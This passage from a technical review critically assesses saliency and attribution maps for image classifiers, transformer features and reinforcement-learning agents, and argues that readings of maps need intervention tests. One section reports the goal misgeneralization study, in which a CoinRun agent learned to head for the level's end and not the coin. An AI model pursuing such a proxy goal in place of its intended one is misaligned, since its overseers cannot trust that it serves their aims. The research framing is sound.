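| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 | 104 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 | 0.129 | 16 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 | 19 |
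| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.02 |

AGOP-Weighted needs one backward pass per image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad each used 50. AGOP-Global only loads a stored map. Both AGOP methods first need a backward pass for every training image, which the times in the table don't include.

Dataset-level information helped most when the signal stayed in the same place. In the linear task, AGOP-Weighted had 44% more overlap than integrated gradients. AGOP-Global's score may be too low, because Katakam counted only the four pixels of the shape in the image as correct. Clark and colleagues count both corners, since a missing T is as informative as a visible L. A perfect map of both corners would score only 0.5 by Katakam's rule.

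In the multiplicative task, the shape changes how much a pixel's value varies. If the noise is centred on zero, the network has to respond to the magnitude of that value, as $f = x^2$ does. The gradient, $2x$, is close to zero whenever the noise at that pixel is small, so one image's map can easily miss the shape. Averaging the squared gradient over many images fills in these gaps, which would explain why AGOP-Global did best on this task.

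When the shape moved, AGOP-Global fell almost to chance. AGOP-Weighted stayed close to the plain gradient, probably because the weights were nearly equal for all pixels.

Katakam concludes that every method fails on XOR because the gradients cancel on average. This explanation applies only to signed gradients, since absolute and squared ones don't cancel. Another of Katakam's measures suggests that the failure wasn't complete, because the brightest pixel of AGOP-Global fell on a shape in 50% of images, compared with 5% for a random map. The overlap scores for XOR are hard to interpret because some are negative, down to −0.142, and an ordinary overlap can't be negative.

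The CLEVR-XAI results are much weaker than the paper's summary of them. Katakam writes that the findings carry over because AGOP-Weighted beat integrated gradients by 18% and AGOP-Global beat it by 37%. But integrated gradients scored below a random map, and AGOP-Weighted only matched one. Weighting also made the brightest pixel less likely to fall on an object (20% of images, down from 28% for the plain gradient). AGOP-Global's brightest pixel never fell on an object, and its small lead in overlap could reflect where objects tend to be in the scenes.

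Katakam's comparison also lacks an edge detector. When Clark and colleagues smoothed the background noise so that neighbouring pixels were correlated, a simple edge filter beat nearly all of their 16 methods on the moving and XOR tasks. They attribute part of the methods' difficulty to background pixels that act as suppressors. Katakam also tried correlated backgrounds, but the networks were right only about half the time, so their maps provide little evidence about this problem.

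### Adversarial training and smoother networks

Shah and colleagues got cleaner maps by changing the network instead of the attribution formula. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the activations early in the network and adds the result back. The third dataset, ImageNette, contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

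| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Sparsity of gradient maps | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Standard | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
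| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Sparsity is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when a single pixel has nearly all of it. Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two datasets but lowered accuracy by about ten points. On ImageNette, the smoothed network lost almost 30 points of accuracy, while sparsity rose by only 0.03.

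Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways. The first was how much a map changed when they added noise to the image without changing the predicted class. The maps of robust networks changed less than those of standard networks, and smoothing reduced the change further. The second measure, output instability, compares the relative change in the map with the change in the class scores. Standard networks did best on this measure on all three datasets, and smoothing removed only part of the difference.

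The second measure may be unfair to robust networks, though. Adversarial training is meant to keep the class scores steady, and because the measure divides by the change in those scores, a smaller change gives a larger ratio even if the map changes no more than before. Sparse maps also contain many values near zero, where even a tiny change is large in relative terms.

In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 out of 5 for standard networks and 3.14 for smoothed ones. The students didn't know which network had produced each map, and the network they trusted least was the most accurate on ordinary images. Their ratings are good evidence that the smoothed network's maps were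 easier to read, but not that the maps were correct.

### A better method or a different model

That study applied the same gradient formula to all three networks, so differences between the networks made some maps cleaner. In the simplified BlockMNIST task, the sum and the threshold classifier both label every unaltered image correctly. Their gradients are both correct, but they describe different functions. The threshold classifier's map therefore doesn't show whether the sum would respond to a small signal.

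Real networks seem to differ in similar ways. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that standard and robust models can depend on very different properties of an image, and finds that the gradients of robust models follow edges and other details that people notice. According to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), those gradients are also much smaller, which a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would hide.

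In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) propose that the pictures may be cleaner because the model's output changes less when an image is made unrealistic, such as by adding speckle, than when it is changed realistically, such as by altering a dog's ears. The gradient then lies mostly along realistic changes, so it looks like part of an image. They found that this property correlated well with how natural the gradients looked, but that too much robustness can harm both the gradients and accuracy.

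Someone still choosing a model could reasonably accept lower accuracy for a more readable map. But if a hospital already uses a standard network, a map of a robust copy trained to replace it in the analysis would explain the wrong network. The original network's noisy map may be harder to read, but it at least describes the sensitivity of the network in use.

### From planted signals to natural images

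Tasks with planted signals can show that a method fails under known conditions. A success is harder to interpret, because planted signals are often unusually easy to see. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their moving shapes, which they had to make very prominent before the networks could learn the task.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how much prominence matters by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their score for telling cats from dogs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

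The maps hardly reflected this. In all three groups of networks, pixels under a watermark received about twice the average attribution. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread during training explained only 2–3% of the variation in its attribution, while its presence in the test image explained 61–70%. Someone who looked only at the first group would have concluded that the maps revealed the shortcut.

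The five methods in this study included integrated gradients but not plain gradients. Several of them multiply by pixel values, which favours bright areas, and for some the effect reversed when bright pixels had low values instead of high ones. Plain gradients aren't multiplied by pixel values, so they may do better, but they would need the same test. The design is useful for testing any method because it compares networks that learned to use a visible object with networks that didn't.

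Natural photographs rarely provide a correct answer to compare an attribution map with, because the background often predicts the label and a network can combine many weak cues from all over the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead places geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and draws the backgrounds for every class from the same source. This makes the scene more complex while keeping the background uninformative.

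Even in a planted task, the mask shows which pixels could be useful, and a network may need only some of them. For example, one or two blocks might be enough to tell a T from an L. Clark and colleagues say that a map of such a subset should count as equally correct, and they chose measures that penalise missing pixels less than wrongly highlighted ones. An overlap score like Katakam's penalises both kinds of error.

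These masks also apply only to class scores. An edge detector inside a BlockMNIST network should respond to the lines of the null block, so a correct map of that feature would be bright there. To test a map of an internal feature in this way, researchers would first have to find out what pattern the feature detects and then plant that pattern.

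## Maps of features inside image models

A planted signal is a useful test because researchers know in advance which pixels matter. They usually don't know what a feature inside a trained network detects, and the common shortcut for finding out is to look at where the feature is most active. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, finds the token with the feature's highest activation in each image and uses the patch at that position as the feature's visual evidence.

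In a transformer, a map of a feature's activations can point to the wrong place. Each token starts as one image patch, but attention copies information between tokens at every layer, so a token in a late layer may mostly hold information from other patches. Suppose three patches show spilled pills, a frowning face and a bare floor, and the numbers $p$ and $f$ measure how clearly the pills and the face appear. Attention copies both numbers into the floor's token, where a feature computes $\text{ReLU}(p + f - 1.5)$. With $p = f = 1$, the feature's activation is 0.5 at the floor and zero at the other two tokens, which hold only their own numbers. Across the pills, face and floor, the activations are $(0, 0, 0.5)$, but the gradient map of the floor's activation is $(1, 1, 0)$. Removing either the pills or the face would switch the feature off, while repainting the floor would not change its activation.

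Han, Kim and Kwak describe a real feature like this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP vision transformer and found a feature they named "Despair". In one image, its strongest activation is on a patch of background floor, while the attribution map highlights spilled pills. They write that the feature fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. If so, painting out either one should switch the feature off, but they support the claim with example maps instead of testing it this way.

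Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, scores every image patch by tracing the feature's activation at one token back through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer. They call the result an effective receptive field. It describes one feature on one image, whereas the term usually refers to an averaged map. Any attribution method can supply the scores, but they prefer AttnLRP.

### How AttnLRP assigns credit

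Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, adapted an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to transformers. LRP starts with the target's value and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, so its scores are contributions rather than sensitivities. If neuron $j$ computes a weighted sum $z_j$ of inputs $x_i$ with weights $W_{ji}$, and has score $R_j$, then input $i$ receives

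$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

An input that supplied 3 of a neuron's total of 4 gets three quarters of that neuron's score. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) In a ReLU network, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Transformers contain other operations, for which Achtibat and colleagues derived separate rules:

- **Products.** Attention multiplies activations by other activations. For $3 \times 4 = 12$, gradient times input credits each factor with 12, or 24 in total. AttnLRP gives each factor 6.
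- **Normalisation.** These layers divide activations by a measure of their own size, so making every input 1% larger hardly changes the output. Gradient times input therefore adds up to almost zero. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the scores through unchanged.
- **Softmax.** AttnLRP uses the derivatives at the actual input and assigns whatever is left over to a bias term.

The computation still takes only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a gradient with altered local derivatives, then averages the absolute scores over a dataset as a proxy for the mean squared gradient. The proxy can fail, as in the example of the two investments, because a large input with a small gradient can still make a large contribution.

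Achtibat and colleagues tested class-score maps on a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. They removed patches from least to most relevant and then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves:

| Method | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Earlier LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 |
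| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Earlier LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

KernelSHAP estimates contributions using many partly masked copies of the image. The γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. This rule accounts for most of the improvement over earlier LRP, and the new attention rules add only 0.13 on this model. Achtibat and colleagues say tuning γ remains crucial for vision transformers.

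Unlike gradients and integrated gradients, AttnLRP also lacks implementation invariance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP gives scores of $(6, 6, 12)$ if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it multiplies the last two first. The gradient is $(12, 8, 6)$ in both cases. They also found that on two text-classification tasks, the earlier LRP with constant attention weights matched the effect of removing one input at a time better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore each token's position information, so their scores don't add up to the full output.

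### Inserting the patches that a map ranks highest

Han, Kim and Kwak checked their feature maps with insertion tests, in which they added whole patches and tracked the feature's activation. In the example with the pills, adding patches in the order given by a correct map restores the full activation after two patches. Ranking patches by activation puts the floor first, so restoring the full activation takes all three.

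One study trained a separate autoencoder for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, using 500 million ImageNet patches. AttnLRP gave the best recovery, ahead of integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), which extends the study, reports that integrated gradients came a close second and that maps generally beat ranking by activation. Maps helped a little even for features that activate on the same part of the image that drives them.

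This is good evidence that attribution finds patches that can activate a feature, but weaker evidence that the feature depends on those patches in the original image, because another patch might also activate it. The comparison is also a poor test of plain gradients as sensitivity maps, since adding a whole patch to a blank image is a large change. The 2026 paper is more careful about causal claims than the first one. It replaces "Causal" in the method's name with "Concept-Anchored", calls the insertion test a proxy, and says it doesn't claim formal causal identification.

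AttnLRP gives each patch a score for every channel. In the extension, Kim, Han and Kwak merge these scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which loses information. For example, a patch with channel scores of +3 and −3 has a net contribution of zero but a merged score of about 4.2. A patch that suppresses the feature can also rank as high as one that drives it, and the merged scores no longer add up to the activation.

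Their examples show why the maps are still useful. One feature in layer 22 fires at seemingly arbitrary places, but its maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they named it "Three". This reading is plausible, and the firing locations alone would hardly have suggested it. It still needs a test on new images, such as checking whether removing one of the three objects lowers the activation.

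### How often the two locations differ

To estimate how common non-local features are, Han, Kim and Kwak inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. They counted a feature as non-local if its most active patches didn't match its attribution map. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were features of the class token, which has no position in the image. The share of non-local features peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

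If those 100 features were a random sample, the true share in that layer would probably lie between 9% and 22%. But they may not be typical, because Matryoshka autoencoders train the first features to work as a small dictionary on their own, so these tend to be more general. The count also depends on the maps being right, and Han, Kim and Kwak acknowledge that judging a mismatch by eye is subjective. Even so, the result suggests that for most features the firing patch is a reasonable place to start looking.

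Knowing which pixels drive a feature may not reveal what the feature means. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows that two features can fire on nearly the same images and regions while one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other encodes how dense it is. A perfect pixel map could look the same for both. The paper's method instead strengthens or weakens a feature and decodes the edited activations back into an image, so that a person can see what changes.

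To check whether these edited pictures help, the researchers asked a language model which of two new images would activate a feature more. Showing the model edited pictures as well as highly activating images made its guesses more accurate in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, but only by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Adding images with low activation helped more in most cases. For bird photographs and the DINOv3 network, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2% with the edited pictures and to 73.0% with the low-activation images.

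The decoder can't process the class token, so for that token's features, Gu and colleagues still use gradients to find the patches each feature depends on. They keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient magnitude. They then score each patch-level feature by multiplying its activation by its effect on the class-token feature, and sum the absolute values over patches so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

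### Grouping channels by what they do to the output

The maps so far show why a feature is active, but not whether the network uses it. Melander and colleagues' method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), starts from the output instead. It looks for groups of channels that drive the output together, then draws a pixel map for each group.

Researchers used integrated gradients with ten steps to measure contributions to ResNet-50's top class score for 50,000 ImageNet images. They summed these over positions to get one number per channel, kept the positive contributions and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. This autoencoder represents each image's channel contributions as a few recurring patterns, called modes, whereas an ordinary one represents activations. Each mode is a set of non-negative weights on the channels. On average across layers, the modes accounted for 85% of the variation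 in contributions.

In the middle layers, these modes matched ImageNet classes better than modes learned from activations did. Melander and colleagues point out that the autoencoder was trained without class labels. But the contributions were computed for the predicted class's score, so they depend on the prediction in a way that activations in the same layer don't. This dependence explains some of the closer match.

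The ablation tests are stronger evidence. For each class, Melander and colleagues removed the highest-weighted channels of the best-matching mode. In a second test, called preservation, they kept only those channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across the classes, the network lost its ability to recognise the target after fewer channels were removed when those channels were chosen from contribution modes rather than activation modes. The test images came from the same 50,000 used to find the modes, so both kinds of mode may have scored better than they would on new images.

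The results were weaker on a vision transformer, ViT-B. Removing a whole MLP or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connections carry information around it. In the last few attention layers, removing just the chosen channels caused roughly half of that drop. Choosing channels by contribution still worked better than choosing them by activation, especially among the late token features. In the deeper half of the network, removing channels chosen by activation hurt other classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues summed contributions over tokens as if tokens were positions in a convolutional layer, and suggest that transformers may not organise information that way.

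### From a group of channels to a picture

To draw a mode's map for one image, Melander and colleagues use the chain-rule split to follow only the paths through its main channels:

1. Take the derivative of the class probability with respect to each selected unit, and multiply it by that unit's derivative with respect to each pixel.
2. Multiply by the pixel's value.
3. Add over positions and channels, keeping only positive contributions.
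4. Average over the three colours.
5. Apply a median filter four pixels wide.
6. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by 7, and cut off anything above 1.
7. Multiply the photograph by the result, so that only the highlighted parts remain visible.

The first step uses a probability, although the modes came from the unnormalised class score. When the network's prediction is nearly certain, the map is therefore very faint, and the rescaling in step 6 hides the faintness. The second step darkens pixels whose value is near zero, as any gradient-times-input map does.

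The paper describes the third step in two ways. The formula in the main text adds signed effects, while the appendix separates positive from negative effects before adding them. The order matters when a pixel acts through two channels in opposite directions:

| Contributions through two channels | Add, then keep the positive part | Keep positive parts, then add | Add, then take the absolute value |
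|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| +4 and −5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −5 and −4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The pixel in the last row has the largest net effect, but it is missing from both positive-only versions, so a viewer would not learn that it matters or that it lowers the class probability. The appendix's order also takes far more computation, because separating the signs first requires a backward pass for every unit, or 1,960 passes for ten channels on a 14 × 14 grid. One pass can produce the signed sum for the whole group.

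The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 16 pixels around it. It removes isolated specks, which may be noise, but also any real detail that fills less than half of the window, such as a line one pixel wide. After the contrast step, every pixel above a seventh of the maximum is fully bright, so one at 15% of the maximum looks the same as the strongest pixel. An absolute-gradient map without these steps would be noisier but would keep the differences in strength and the pixels that count against the class.

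Melander and colleagues show two modes that match the class "violin". The modes' maps pick out similar things, such as shiny wood and hands, in images from different classes. The last step displays pieces of the photograph itself, which makes the pictures easy to recognise, but a mask that only roughly covered the right area would also look convincing.

### Does the map add up to the group's contribution?

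Melander and colleagues write that the map, before this processing, sums to the mode's contribution. For one hidden unit $h_j$, let $a_j$ be the derivative of the output with respect to that unit. The map's total is then

$$a_j\,\big(\nabla h_j \cdot x\big).$$

This equals $a_j h_j$, a standard measure of the unit's contribution, only if $\nabla h_j \cdot x = h_j$. FullGrad starts from this property, which holds for ReLU networks without biases. ResNet-50's normalisation layers add constants that act as biases.

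In the three-pixel network, a bias of −0.1 on the second hidden unit makes the map's sum a third too large. With this bias, the unit has an activation of 0.3. The feature's derivative with respect to the unit is 2, so the unit contributes 0.6. Integrated gradients from an all-zero image also gives 0.6, but the map sums to $2 \times (0.5 + 0.2 - 0.3) = 0.8$. Without the bias, all three values are 0.8.

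In the appendix, Melander and colleagues make the claim true by defining the contribution as the sum of the map, and they call this version "trivially complete". But the modes come from integrated gradients, so the map's total need not match the contribution that put a channel in the group. Melander and colleagues also derive an exact map for integrated gradients, but they used the other formula for their pictures because it needs less computation.

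### Testing the pixels as well as the channels

The ablation and preservation tests support the claim that the selected channels matter for a class. They don't test the pixel maps, because the results would be the same even if every map were wrong. The insertion test in Causal Feature Explanation does check the patches in the map, but not whether the network uses the feature.

One could test CODEC's maps by changing the highlighted pixels in the photograph and measuring the mode's contribution again. If the map is accurate, the contribution should fall more than it does after the same change to another region. The two regions should have the same size and shape, because large holes damage an image more than scattered ones do. One could also edit pixels that the map leaves dark, to check whether discarding negative contributions hid anything important.

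In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, built on a version of CLIP for skin images. Two of the sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" represented red or pink colouring. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a second classifier with random variation along the direction of the red feature, and its accuracy on melanomas fell by only 5.1 percentage points when they added red.

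Dreyer and colleagues interpret the red colouring as a background artefact, but redness in the lesion itself can be a real sign of melanoma. Changing the colour of a whole image shows that the classifier depends on redness. To find out whether it depends on redness in the lesion or in the surrounding skin, researchers would have to colour the two areas separately.

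## Maps of what game-playing agents respond to

Video game scenes are much easier to alter for this kind of test than skin photographs, which need careful individual editing, because a program draws every frame. Researchers can delete an enemy or move a wall by changing the program's variables, and the game draws the new scene like any other. Many games also keep the score, walls and lanes in the same place throughout, so it makes sense to average pixels over thousands of frames. Since the network plays the game, researchers can also check whether changing the scene alters its behaviour.

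The networks in this section learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward such as points. A network trained this way to choose actions is called an agent.

### Two maps of a driving game

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made absolute-gradient maps for agents that play Atari games. Their network takes the last few frames and splits into two streams. One estimates the value $V(s)$, the total reward the agent can expect from situation $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The other estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much better action $a$ is than the alternatives. The network combines them into a score for each of the $K$ actions:

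$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big).$$

Wang and colleagues differentiated the state value $V(s)$ and the advantage $A(s,a^*)$ of the best action $a^*$ with respect to the input frames. They drew the maps $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ and $|\nabla_s A(s,a^*)|$ in red over the grey frames.

Wang and colleagues show two moments from Enduro, a driving game. With no car directly ahead, the value map was bright on the score and on the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly dark, but it became bright when a car was immediately in front. They concluded that the advantage stream responds only to cars close ahead, "so as to avoid collisions". This is plausible, since steering hardly matters on an empty road, but they based it on looking at the maps. They didn't remove a car or change the score to see how either output changed.

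The advantage map also shares a weakness with maps of class scores before a softmax. The network subtracts the average advantage, so a pixel that raises every action's advantage equally doesn't affect which action the network chooses. If the maps use the stream's raw output, as the formula suggests, such a pixel would still be bright. Mapping the difference between two actions' advantages would avoid this.

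Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, mapped the same two streams for agents playing Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game. They found plain gradients too noisy to help much with debugging. Guided backpropagation gave clearer pictures, and in one agent it showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream. They found two programming errors there, although the agent was already scoring more than 3,000 points. They could therefore check their reading of the map against the code, which wasn't possible for the Enduro reading.

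For another Seaquest agent, the value map highlighted the oxygen bar, but the agent had never learned to surface for air. An object can affect an agent's estimate of future reward even if the agent hasn't learned how to respond to it.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents.

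| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring small areas | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The Enduro reading is one of the 21 claims from gradient maps. Another is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that nobody has defined "misunderstanding" for the network, so it is unclear what observation could prove this claim wrong.

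In two of the three tests, researchers changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route, so researchers put an extra pellet right beside a path it had followed in training. The agent kept to its route and did not eat the pellet. In Space Invaders, researchers inverted the enemy formation. An agent that tended to shoot from the left kept doing so and failed to clear the formation. Both results support the original claims, so a map can suggest a correct hypothesis.

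Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which object is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. They tried this on three claims of their own in ToyBox, a version of some Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. They trained one kind of agent on Breakout and Amidar (a maze game similar to Pac-Man) and made gradient, blurring and masking maps.

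In Breakout, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel was bright in the maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

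This is good evidence that the agent has no general rule of aiming at tunnels. It is weaker evidence against the map, which may correctly describe a network that responds to tunnels only in some places. The test also measured brightness rather than aim, so it doesn't show whether the agent still sent the ball towards the moved tunnel.

In maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent was using the score to keep track of its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at similar intervals, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. The score's brightness in the maps hardly differed from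 the original game.

Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps don't determine the behaviour. For gradient maps, they report the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward in three cases. It was 0.26 to 0.29, so one accounts for at most 8% of the variation in the other. Even this weak correlation may be partly an artefact, because they set the brightness to zero once the agent had died.

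But the experiment also supports the most basic reading of the map, that the agent's play depended on the score. The score was bright on the map, and changing it made the agent play worse. The brightness need not change when the score does. If an output is $3x$, for example, changing $x$ changes the output but leaves the gradient at 3. The map couldn't show how the agent used the score.

In maps of an agent playing Amidar, nearby enemies seemed brighter than distant ones, as if the agent were watching for collisions. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness in gradient maps was between −0.06 and −0.15, so the pattern was very weak. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies and reported no effect on brightness in any of the three kinds of map. The gradient result is doubtful because the paper lists a slope of exactly zero and a p-value of zero for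 all five enemies. If there were truly no relationship, the p-value would be near 1. The zeros look more like an error in the measurement or the table than a real result.

None of the three stories held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but researchers need an experiment to support it. Three cases, chosen because they looked interesting or were already popular, can't show how often such stories fail. The survey is stronger evidence for the argument because it shows that researchers almost never checked such stories. Practice seems to have changed slowly since then. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes maps of agents as primarily exploratory, and proposes a more systematic way to use them.

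### Editing the agent in CoinRun

Researchers can also edit the agent. In 2020, a team edited an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it must avoid saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new level each time and scrolls to keep the agent in the centre, so a given pixel shows different things from frame to frame. The team looked for features in the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of averaging pixels.

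They used integrated gradients, starting from all-zero activations, to attribute the network's value estimate to each channel and position in that layer. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few non-negative patterns, to find groups of channels whose attributions tended to occur together. They looked at the image patches that activated each group most and labelled the groups as buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

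To test two of these labels, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the corresponding direction in the activations. If the labels were right, the edited agent should start running into that particular hazard. They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage it failed, by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
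| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Failures from buzzsaws rose about 34-fold, and the others hardly changed. The second edit also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can turn around. This is some of the best evidence in the field that a label on a feature was right, since the agent made the mistakes one would expect from the label. But the labels were incomplete. When the team made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited agent failed less often with visible buzzsaws, so it must have had some other way of detecting them.

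The edits don't test the team's interpretations of single frames. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98%, and the map suggested that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The team based this explanation only on looking at the map, and could have tested it by repainting the shape.

The team also found that features were much harder to interpret in agents trained on few levels. On average, two researchers judged 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at. If the pattern is real, maps of Atari agents may be hard to interpret too, because these agents see much the same screens repeatedly and can do well by memorising them.

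### When the value map is right about the wrong thing

In CoinRun the coin and the end wall normally appear together. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when they come into view. A network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimates on ordinary levels would be the same.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared a CoinRun agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is good evidence that the value estimate depends on reaching the end rather than on the coin, but it doesn't show whether the wall at the end of the level or something else there raises the value. The researchers therefore made gradient maps of the estimate, in which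 the wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

To test whether the agent was trying to reach the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials. The part of the network that chose actions had apparently learned to move right, while the part that estimated value had learned to predict a reward at the wall. A map of the value could therefore be correct and still mislead readers about why the agent moved as it did.

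### Wayfarer's maps of Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge

In 2026, Lintunen and Machado made maps for features that an agent uses to invent its own goals. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns features that change slowly as it plays. Each feature gives it two skills to practise, one rewarded for raising the feature and the other for lowering it. In a large maze, a slowly changing feature might distinguish one wing from another, so practising these skills would teach the agent to travel between them.

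Practising a feature goes wrong if the feature follows something the agent can't control. In Freeway, the agent moves up or down to cross a road full of cars. Lintunen and Machado applied Hilton's 2024 method, which accounts for both a feature's sensitivity and how much the pixels vary, to frames saved during play. The map of the slowest-changing feature highlighted the two slowest cars. An agent practising that feature would earn rewards for traffic it couldn't influence.

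They then trained Wayfarer's feature network to also predict, from two frames some steps apart, the first action the agent had taken between them. This encourages the network to record things that the agent's actions affect. After this change, the map of the slowest feature highlighted only the agent's vertical position.

The contrast between the maps is fairly convincing, because the bright areas differ even though the same kinds of things move in both cases. But both maps were interpreted by eye, and each comes from a single training run. Hilton's method can also highlight pixels that only correlate with the ones the feature uses, so the feature might follow just one of the two cars. A direct test would freeze the cars while the agent crosses, then hold the agent still while the cars move, and record the feature's activation each time.

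Lintunen and Machado tested the training change itself across ten games, and agents trained with it scored better overall than agents trained without it. This shows that the change helped, but the scores do not depend on what the maps look like.

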